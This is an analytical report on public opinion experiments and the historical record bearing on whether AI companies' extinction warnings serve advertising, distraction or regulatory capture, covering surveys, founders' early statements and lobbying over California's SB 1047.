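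But the survey was online, and in some poorer countries it reached mainly urban and educated people. Whole-population data in the same Stanford report show higher AI use in richer countries. Employers' support for AI also differs between countries. In India, for example, about 85% to 90% of respondents said their organisation supported the use of AI through things like training and clear policies. An employee who is given a chatbot and training at work may use it every day, whatever they think of the company that built it.

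## Experiments on stated motives and the credibility of warnings

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether beliefs about a company's motives change people's other views, because researchers randomly choose who learns about a motive. The clearest experiments concern charity campaigns and drug trials. Experiments on AI have mostly varied what a message says or who delivers it, and rarely why a company might have sent it.

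### Admitting self-interest

The marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested whether a company can reduce scepticism by admitting that it gains from a good cause. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes how 160 students at a university on the US West Coast read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. In one scenario, a software company paid its employees to tutor people who couldn't use computers. Some students read only that the company hoped to relieve a major social problem, while others read that it also hoped to expand the market for its software.

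When the commercial benefit was obvious, companies that didn't mention it were rated lower on qualities such as sincerity, while admitting it did not seem to hurt a company. Forehand and Grier concluded that people object more to a company deceiving them about its profit than to the profit itself. The penalty was largest when students thought about the company's reasons before rating it. Pollsters may therefore get more suspicious answers if they ask why a company acted before asking whether people trust it.

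However, among students who had not noticed the benefit, companies that admitted it did worse than those that didn't. An AI company that admitted its warnings attract customers might win some credit from critics who already thought so, but it would also suggest the idea to people who hadn't thought of it. That group could be large, since only about a quarter of respondents in the Politico poll called the warnings a marketing stunt.

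The experiment also differs from an AI warning because learning of the software company's motive gave people no reason to doubt that computer illiteracy existed. Someone who learns that a warning about AI helps sales may doubt the danger as well as the company.

### When good works backfire

*The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reports three experiments. In the first, 128 students read about a fictitious tobacco company. Some learned that it supported cancer charities, which deal with a harm its product causes, and others that it supported environmental charities. The information came from either the company's advertising or an independent rating organisation. A control group read nothing about charity. The second experiment repeated the design with 124 students, using the oil company Exxon and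 a newspaper article as the independent source. For Exxon, the environment was the cause linked to the harm it does, and cancer was the unrelated cause.

Students rated the company from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favourable:

| What students learned | Tobacco company | Exxon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about charity | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| It supports a cause linked to its own harm, from its advertising | 2.31 | 2.03 |
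| It supports a cause linked to its own harm, from an independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| It supports an unrelated cause, from its advertising | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| It supports an unrelated cause, from an independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

A company that advertised its support for a cause linked to its own harm ended up with a worse image than if it had said nothing. Independent news of support for an unrelated cause improved its image. Advertising support for an unrelated cause made no statistically detectable difference, nor did independent news of support for a linked one.

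The third experiment, with 139 students, added figures for how much a company gave to charity and how much it spent advertising the donation. Everyone in the main groups learned from advertising that the company supported cancer charities. When the tobacco company had given $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on advertising, its rating rose from 3.27 to 4.17. When the sums were reversed, its rating fell to 1.63. Even the rating of a nicotine patch maker, which students liked much better at the start, fell from 5.65 to 4.21 when the company spent more on advertising than on the charities.

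In all three experiments, students were nearly certain that the company wanted to improve its image, whatever else they had read. Their ratings of the company tracked whether they thought it also cared about the cause. This is encouraging for AI companies, since it suggests that people can recognise a selfish motive without treating it as the only one. But the students rated the company before they rated its sincerity, so some may have disliked the company and then described its motives to match. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the advertising changed the ratings than that perceived sincerity was the reason.

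AI safety research addresses harm that an AI company's own products could cause, much as cancer research does for a cigarette maker. By analogy, an AI company that advertises its safety work may hurt itself, and would do better if outsiders reported the work or if it plainly spent more on safety than on publicity. The analogy is weaker in that safety research, unlike a donation to a cancer charity, can make the company's product safer, so customers have a reason to value it even if they think the company is vain.

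### Doctors and industry money

The students who judged the fictitious cigarette maker had little expertise and nothing at stake. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave trained physicians a harder task. They wrote 27 summaries of invented trials, combining three made-up drugs, three levels of scientific rigour and three kinds of funding information. Each summary either mentioned no funding, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a large drug company in which the lead author also had a financial interest. Of the 503 internists they approached, 269 took part, and each read three summaries.

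The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. They also judged industry-funded trials less favourably at every level of rigour. According to Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*, industry funding lowered the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug by 32%, compared with a summary that mentioned no funding. If half of doctors would otherwise have been willing, that would reduce the share to about 40%. Industry funding also lowered the odds of having confidence in the results by 29% and of rating the trial as highly rigorous by 37%, although the design was the same. The differences were larger when industry funding was compared with NIH funding.

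NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Some may have shown the scepticism they thought was expected of a careful doctor. The researchers also combined company funding with the author's financial interest, so the results don't show which of the two influenced the doctors.

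Other trials have found less effect from disclosing funding or conflicts of interest. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable and relevant whether or not they learned that industry had paid for it. The researchers contrasted this result with psychiatrists' general attitudes to the industry. People may say they distrust a funder but not apply that distrust when they judge a particular document.

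People disagree about whether the doctors in Kesselheim's study were unfair to industry trials. The journal's editor argued that a trial's influence on practice should depend on the quality of the information in its full report. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* replies that a reader can't see withheld data, unpublished failures or a ghostwriter. If those are more common in industry trials, doctors are right to trust such trials less, even when the reports look the same, although nobody can say how much less. The same reasoning applies when an AI company tests the safety of its own model, because readers can't assess any tests it left out.

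Every invented trial in Kesselheim's study reported that the drug worked, so the results apply most directly to an AI company's reassurances, such as a report that its new model passed its safety tests. A company that warns that its own model is dangerous is more like a drug maker publishing evidence against its own drug. People may be less sceptical of such a warning, since the Dutch psychiatrists read the summary more critically when it reported a positive outcome.

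### Pledges

People can also trust a company too much when it says it is ethical. *Ethics and Illusions* describes a laboratory market in which sellers knew more than buyers about what they were selling and issued a public report before an auction. Signing an ethical statement did not make sellers misreport less, but it made buyers trust them more, which often led to better terms for the sellers. Buyers consistently struggled to correct for the bias in the reports.

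A signature cost these sellers nothing, so a buyer who reasoned about incentives should have learned little from it. AI companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, and the market experiment suggests that such commitments could win trust whether or not they change what a company does. No equivalent experiment seems to have been done on an AI company's pledge. Pledges might win less trust for a well-known company, because the public can compare its earlier promises with what it did afterward, while the laboratory buyers had only the signature.

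### Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

The distraction theory makes a factual claim about where people's attention goes, as well as a claim about motive. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

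The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in subject but not in tone. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

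Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points.

One result from the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few will look positive by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero.

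The result also went against at least one researcher's apparent sympathies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom", a phrase that someone who wanted to defend warnings about extinction would not use.

The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make individuals forget about deepfakes, but they are weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, while a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

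*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at that wider debate and finds the distraction claim "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This doesn't fully answer the claim, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction. None of this evidence shows what the companies intended, because a company can try to distract people and fail.

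### Who delivers the message

If people judge a warning partly by the speaker's motive, the same words should persuade them more when the speaker has nothing to gain. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the speaker in an experiment with 2,142 US adults. Some participants read that AI saves energy and others that it uses a lot of it, in a text from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read neither message.

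The content of the message affected people's views much more than who delivered it. On a scale from -100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and the positive one raised them by 21. Whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI in it.

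The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is a weak test of whether motives matter. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, and neither speaker had an obvious financial interest. In theory, an executive whose company sells AI would persuade people less than an academic, or one who warned against their own product might persuade them more, but the experiment did not include an executive.

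Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment that did include companies. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The post came from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared and trusted AI. The description published with the data gives no results, and the listed measures don't include support for regulation. With 12 combinations of source and type of risk, each group had only about 53 people, so the experiment could miss modest differences between responses to company posts and scientist posts.

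No experiment seems to have compared the credibility of warnings from an AI executive with that of warnings from a former employee. This comparison would be especially useful after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, whose warning reached far more people than most company statements do. A former employee may know as much as an executive and gain less from the company's success, though critics can suggest other motives, such as resentment or a wish to sell a book.

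### Motives of the machine

A few experiments tell people about motives in AI, but these are the motives of a chatbot or the motives behind a recommendation. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites Farmer and Harding's finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, compared with one recommended by a human. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a chatbot tried to change participants' beliefs after researchers gave some of them a general warning. In one study, another group got the warning plus an account of the model's specific motives in the conversation.

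People may normally assume that software has no ulterior motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports that, for this reason, consumers preferred an AI to a human for checking that a company met ethical standards. In one experiment, some participants were told that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Participants were then asked whether they would buy the company's running shoes.

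How companies and journalists describe chatbots also changes what people think these systems are. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video credited the models more strongly with mental capacities, such as intentions or memory. The researchers found the same effect nine months later in a second study with 604 people. In that study, people who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

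Chen and colleagues measured beliefs about the model, which are closer to theories of operation than to theories of motive. Someone who believes that a chatbot has intentions might blame it, rather than the company that trained it, for flattering them. An experiment could test this by showing people the same videos and then asking whom they blame for a chatbot's misconduct.

### The missing link to regulation

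No experiment seems to have changed what people believe about an AI company's motives and then measured their support for regulation. The closest is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or to technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

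Respondents favoured safety by 12 percentage points, about four times their preference for government over company authority. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The experiment doesn't show why people held these preferences. Someone who chose the government may think that firms are greedy, or may only object that voters can't remove a chief executive.

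Lundgren and Tallberg also asked the same people how far they trusted technology firms and their government, and whether AI requires regulation. After accounting for other differences, they found no significant relationship between support for regulation and trust in either firms or government. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. By contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that those who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Perceived risk also predicted support.

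Distrust of companies could still matter despite the results of the seven-country survey, because it could affect support for rules through perceived risk. A person who stops trusting OpenAI might decide that AI is more dangerous and therefore want stricter rules. Comparing only people who see the same level of danger hides this effect. It is just as possible that fear of AI causes both distrust and support for rules. Surveys taken at one time are consistent with either explanation, but an experiment could distinguish between them.

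In such an experiment, all participants would read the same warning from a fictional AI company. A third would read only the warning. Another third would also read internal messages in which managers expected the warning to attract customers, and the rest would read messages in which managers expected to lose customers and published it anyway. Everyone would then say whether they supported a particular law, how dangerous they thought AI was, and why they thought the company had given the warning. The question about motives should come last, since Forehand and Grier found that thinking about a company's reasons can change how people judge it.

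The average effect could hide opposing reactions. Suppose that, out of 100 people who learn that a warning was a sales tactic, ten stop supporting the law because they no longer believe in the danger, and ten others start supporting it because they think the company needs restraining. Total support would be unchanged, although 20 people had changed their minds. Researchers could separate these reactions by telling half of each experimental group that an independent laboratory had confirmed the danger. Among those people, any remaining effect of motive would have little to do with doubts about whether the danger was real.

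Experiments would also measure changes in support better if they asked about a law that divides people about evenly. Almost everyone in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards, which leaves little room for support to rise. If support started at 50%, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, compared with the roughly 25 students per group in the study by Yoon and colleagues.

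### Size and duration

The effects in these experiments vary a great deal, even after allowing for the length of each scale:

| Experiment | What changed | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, tobacco company spending more on advertising than on charity | Rating of the company | 27% lower |
| Brodeur and colleagues, negative message | Belief that AI helps the environment | 15% lower |
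| Hoes and Gilardi, catastrophe headlines, first experiment | AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe | 7% higher |
| Brodeur and colleagues, negative message | Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | 3% higher |

In the environmental experiment, the negative message shifted beliefs roughly five times as much as it shifted support for regulation, though the comparison is rough because the scales measure different things. People who learn something bad about AI don't automatically want a new law, partly because many already wanted one. The evidence for the regulation effect is also fairly weak. It was statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted in advance.

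Yoon and colleagues found much larger effects using students and an invented company, and they acknowledge that their contrasts were stronger than those companies usually present in real life. Many people already have an opinion of OpenAI, so one more fact about it should change their opinion less than it would for an unfamiliar company. Published effects from small studies also tend to be too large, because a small study usually needs a large effect to reach significance and get published.

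Very little is known about how long any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi describe no later survey of the same participants. Chen and colleagues showed that their video still worked when people watched it nine months later, but not that its effect on a viewer lasted nine months. In most experiments of this kind, people are required to read a short text, see nobody contradict it, and answer questions within minutes. News readers skim, forget and hear replies, so a single article probably affects them less than it would affect participants in an experiment.

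Longer exposure to an argument can accompany larger changes in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk, conversation and question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect the mood at the event.

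People may also change their beliefs without acting on them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, based partly on a message test with 1,063 respondents. Several of them work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in learning which messages work, and perhaps also in recommending a change of strategy.

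Years of news could have a much larger effect than one article, since repetition makes an explanation familiar and friends pass it on. The effect could also be smaller, if stories about sincere engineers and stories about cynical executives cancel out. A survey experiment can't easily measure this effect, because its control group has been exposed to the same news. By 2026, many participants will have heard the claim that AI warnings are marketing before the experiment begins. Showing them another article with that claim measures only what the extra article adds, which could be close to nothing even if the earlier ones had convinced them.

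## Whether the record supports the charge that safety warnings are self-serving

Only documents and conduct can show what a company's motive was, because experiments can only test whether a stated motive changes people's minds. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks this evidence already refutes the charge that AI companies' warnings are self-serving. He calls the advertising, distraction and regulatory capture theories "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

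The three theories predict different things, so a fact that counts against one may leave another untouched:

| Theory | Evidence to expect if it is true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings start when there is something to sell and come mainly from people who profit | People with nothing to sell give similar warnings, and many sellers of AI don't |
| Distraction | Companies bring up extinction when lawmakers are discussing present harms | Companies discuss present harms with lawmakers and leave out extinction |
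| Regulatory capture | Companies that warn also support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves | Companies that warn oppose new rules, or support ones that cost them most |

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% thought AI safety research should be a higher priority. He writes that most of those surveyed were academics with no company affiliation.

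AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the methods used in this series of surveys. For the 2023 survey, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. The medians for industry and academic researchers were both at least 5%.

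It is still a little too strong to say that researchers are "just as concerned" as AI company leaders. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. If more than half did so in 2024, the median estimate was at least 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–30% for Elon Musk, although the people it lists define disaster in different ways. The typical researcher may therefore be less worried than these two leaders, but is much too worried for the fear to be a marketing invention.

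Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He accepts that people inside the companies believe what they say and that it "isn't just marketing hype". But he argues that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the same Rationalist community, a movement that promotes clear reasoning and has long worried about AI. If so, experts inside and outside the companies may agree because they learned the idea from each other. This is a good reason not to count each insider's warning as independent evidence. But it doesn't explain the survey results, since only 10.3% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the subject.

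Alexander also names individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. But such a list depends on who compiles it, and LeCun, who now runs an AI company, puts the risk below 0.01%. Giving something up is more informative than making a speech because it is a costly signal. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

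*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's main example of an early warning comes from Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no AI product to sell, he joined a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

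Amodei spent much of that discussion arguing that MIRI was too pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and later fills the universe with smiley faces. According to the summary by MIRI (2014), Amodei and another participant, Jacob Steinhardt, found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make mistakes that stopped them from working. He also doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous if nobody could understand its components. He thought people would rally behind safety fairly easily, but he agreed that an AI with disastrous goals was possible in principle.

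The transcript shows that Amodei took the subject seriously more than seven years before Anthropic existed, but it does not contain "the exact same warnings" he gives now.

Alexander's evidence from 2017 is a better match. Amodei then worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit without a commercial product. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He worried that competing developers would neglect it in an arms race, and hoped they could cooperate instead. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to the *New Yorker*, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money and win.

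In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei again asks competing companies and countries to coordinate. He evidently wanted this before he had a company that could profit from it.

Other founders discussed the dangers of AI before they started their companies. Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Musk was warning about AI in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

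An early warning shows that a founder didn't invent the fear to sell a later product, but it doesn't explain why the founder repeats or drops the warning years later. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a worldwide success, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't think humanity would go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, or the subject may have become inconvenient.

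Musk's record is mixed in another way. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up, but Musk had been worried about AI for almost a decade.

### Who uses the warnings to sell

Leaders of the largest technology firms have usually played down the danger of extinction from AI. If talking about it helped sell AI, most companies that sell AI should do so. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

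Mark Zuckerberg apparently expected Elon Musk's warnings about AI to hurt the industry. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

A defender of the advertising theory can reply that companies have different incentives to give warnings. In 2015 a new laboratory needed to attract talented researchers and investors, and a claim to be handling the most dangerous technology in history might have helped. Microsoft already had customers and had more to lose from frightening them. This is plausible, but the theory can be tested only if its defenders say in advance which companies will give warnings.

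In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, described the incentives to spread fear about AI. Investors may reason that technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear is also an easy way for a company to get attention, and it lets the company present its own product as the safe one. People who sell regulatory compliance services gain from new laws.

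Ng also describes how warnings could escalate without anyone lying. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives praise, and makes a stronger one. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said in public. This could explain why people with no company to promote become more alarmed over time, which the advertising theory can't. It explains the surveyed researchers' answers less well, because the organisers didn't publish them under people's names, so nobody won praise for a frightening one.

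Ng's list gives reasons to expect exaggeration, but it is not evidence that any particular person exaggerated. He acknowledges that a given person's motives are hard to guess. He also discloses his own interest, since he strongly supports open-source AI and thinks fear-driven rules would burden it.

The timing of Amodei's essays doesn't show whether the warnings are self-serving either. In October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, he published a long and mostly hopeful essay about what AI could do for the world. In September 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, he published a warning. The warning fits well with the theory that fear attracts investors, but the earlier essay is hard to reconcile with it.

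Alexander's argument that these plots would be foolish is somewhat persuasive. A warning can make people want the product stopped, and by September 2026 about three quarters of Americans wanted the companies to slow down or stop. But companies sometimes adopt foolish publicity strategies, as Cox Media Group did with its "Active Listening" service.

The founders' early statements and the views of outside experts together make it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell AI. They don't rule out the weaker version of the advertising theory, in which people who believe a warning also notice that it impresses investors and time it with that in mind.

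### Whether the warnings were meant to distract

The evidence for a deliberate distraction is weaker. When Altman testified before the US Senate in May 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as areas of concern, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said that AI could cause significant harm to the world, but he didn't mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A company trying to divert lawmakers from present harms would more likely have raised extinction at the hearing.

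Companies can also resist rules about present harms more directly, through ordinary lobbying that doesn't depend on frightening anyone. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. *Time* magazine reported the details in June 2023.

Experts seem to be concerned about both kinds of harm at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them in late 2025 to assess 24 risks in three rounds. They thought that if nothing changed, 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance within five years of causing a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and cyberattacks but also unemployment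 and environmental harm.

Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, makes a milder complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. He thinks science-fiction scenarios mainly give people an outlet for their fear and do little to show what a realistic policy would be. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, so he has an interest in keeping attention on present disputes, but his complaint could still be correct. Headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms in the experiment, but that result doesn't refute his complaint, because people can worry about both without knowing what law to pass.

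### Bills and lobbying

Political scientists usually reserve "regulatory capture" for cases in which an industry controls the agency that oversees it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The United States has no agency that decides which AI companies may enter the market, so the available evidence is about what companies have asked for rather than which rivals have been excluded.

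At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, which could have led to regulatory capture. He also said that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source projects. The proposal could still have protected OpenAI, because a small rival would have needed a licence as soon as its models were good enough to compete.

When lawmakers proposed binding rules, however, several of the companies that had warned about extinction resisted them. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The companies' positions on the bill matched their public warnings to very different degrees:

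| Company | What its leader had said about the danger | Position on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Opposed it, and argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed the same statement | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the same statement | Asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
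| xAI | Musk had warned about AI for a decade | Musk supported it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Opposed it |

Meta's position was consistent with its leader's public views. The positions of OpenAI and Google are harder to explain, since both companies opposed a bill aimed at the kind of disaster their leaders had warned about. Someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still think a particular bill is badly written, or that 50 states shouldn't each have their own rules. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI, which is hard to reconcile with the licences he had proposed two years earlier.

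These letters and testimonies are more useful than the companies' official lobbying reports. Federal reports in the United States list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but companies don't have to disclose whether they supported or opposed each bill.

The dispute over the California bill counts against the simplest capture theory, in which companies frighten lawmakers to get strict regulation. It doesn't refute a subtler theory, in which large companies seek rules that protect them from small rivals. The bill offered little such protection because it exempted developers who spent less than $100 million on training a model. A company seeking that protection might have opposed this bill and supported another.

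Writers with very different politics share the subtler suspicion. Noah (2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*'s *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The libertarian magazine Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry less transparent and more concentrated. That second argument doesn't depend on companies' motives, since fear could concentrate the industry even if no company had planned it.

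### Sincere concern that also pays

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most serious case against Amodei. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing its first public share sale, and Karpf writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

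A share sale is some evidence about priorities, but it doesn't distinguish very well between the theories. An executive who cared only about money would sell shares, but so might one who feared AI and believed that a careful company needed a great deal of money to stay ahead of careless ones. Postponing the sale would have been more informative, because Anthropic would have given something up by waiting.

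Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Under one, the government would require every company to do the kinds of testing Anthropic already does, which would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. But a company that did this testing because it thought it necessary would also want others to do it. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which would be strange if they expected his plan to put them at a disadvantage. All three could still gain from rules that kept out newcomers, or from avoiding Karpf's tougher alternative, in which the Federal Trade Commission holds companies liable for the harm their products cause.

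One of Karpf's objections would hold even if everyone involved were honest. Amodei wants outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, to work inside each company with access like an employee's. Karpf asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to act as a check on the company. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to admit them and can punish violations.

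This form of self-interest can be unconscious. Amodei can want safer AI and still prefer the safety rules that suit his company. Alexander's arguments about early statements and outside experts are not evidence against this. As with Anthropic's political donations, a better test would be whether the company supported rules that burden it more than they burden its competitors.

### Whether the motive affects the truth of the warning

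The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a chief executive's ability to make money by discussing AI's danger doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. It recommends judging arguments about how AI systems would behave instead of arguing about executives. Ng, who thinks the danger of extinction is unrealistic, gives similar advice about policy. He would rather argue about what a law would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source AI, than about why someone supports it.

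Motives matter when people can't check a claim for themselves. If Anthropic reports that a model behaved dangerously in an internal test, readers have to rely partly on the company's honesty. Motives matter less for a general argument, such as that superhuman AI would be hard to control, because critics can examine it as well as Anthropic can.

If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives readers no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger. Many people instead treat the company's self-interest as evidence that the danger isn't real.

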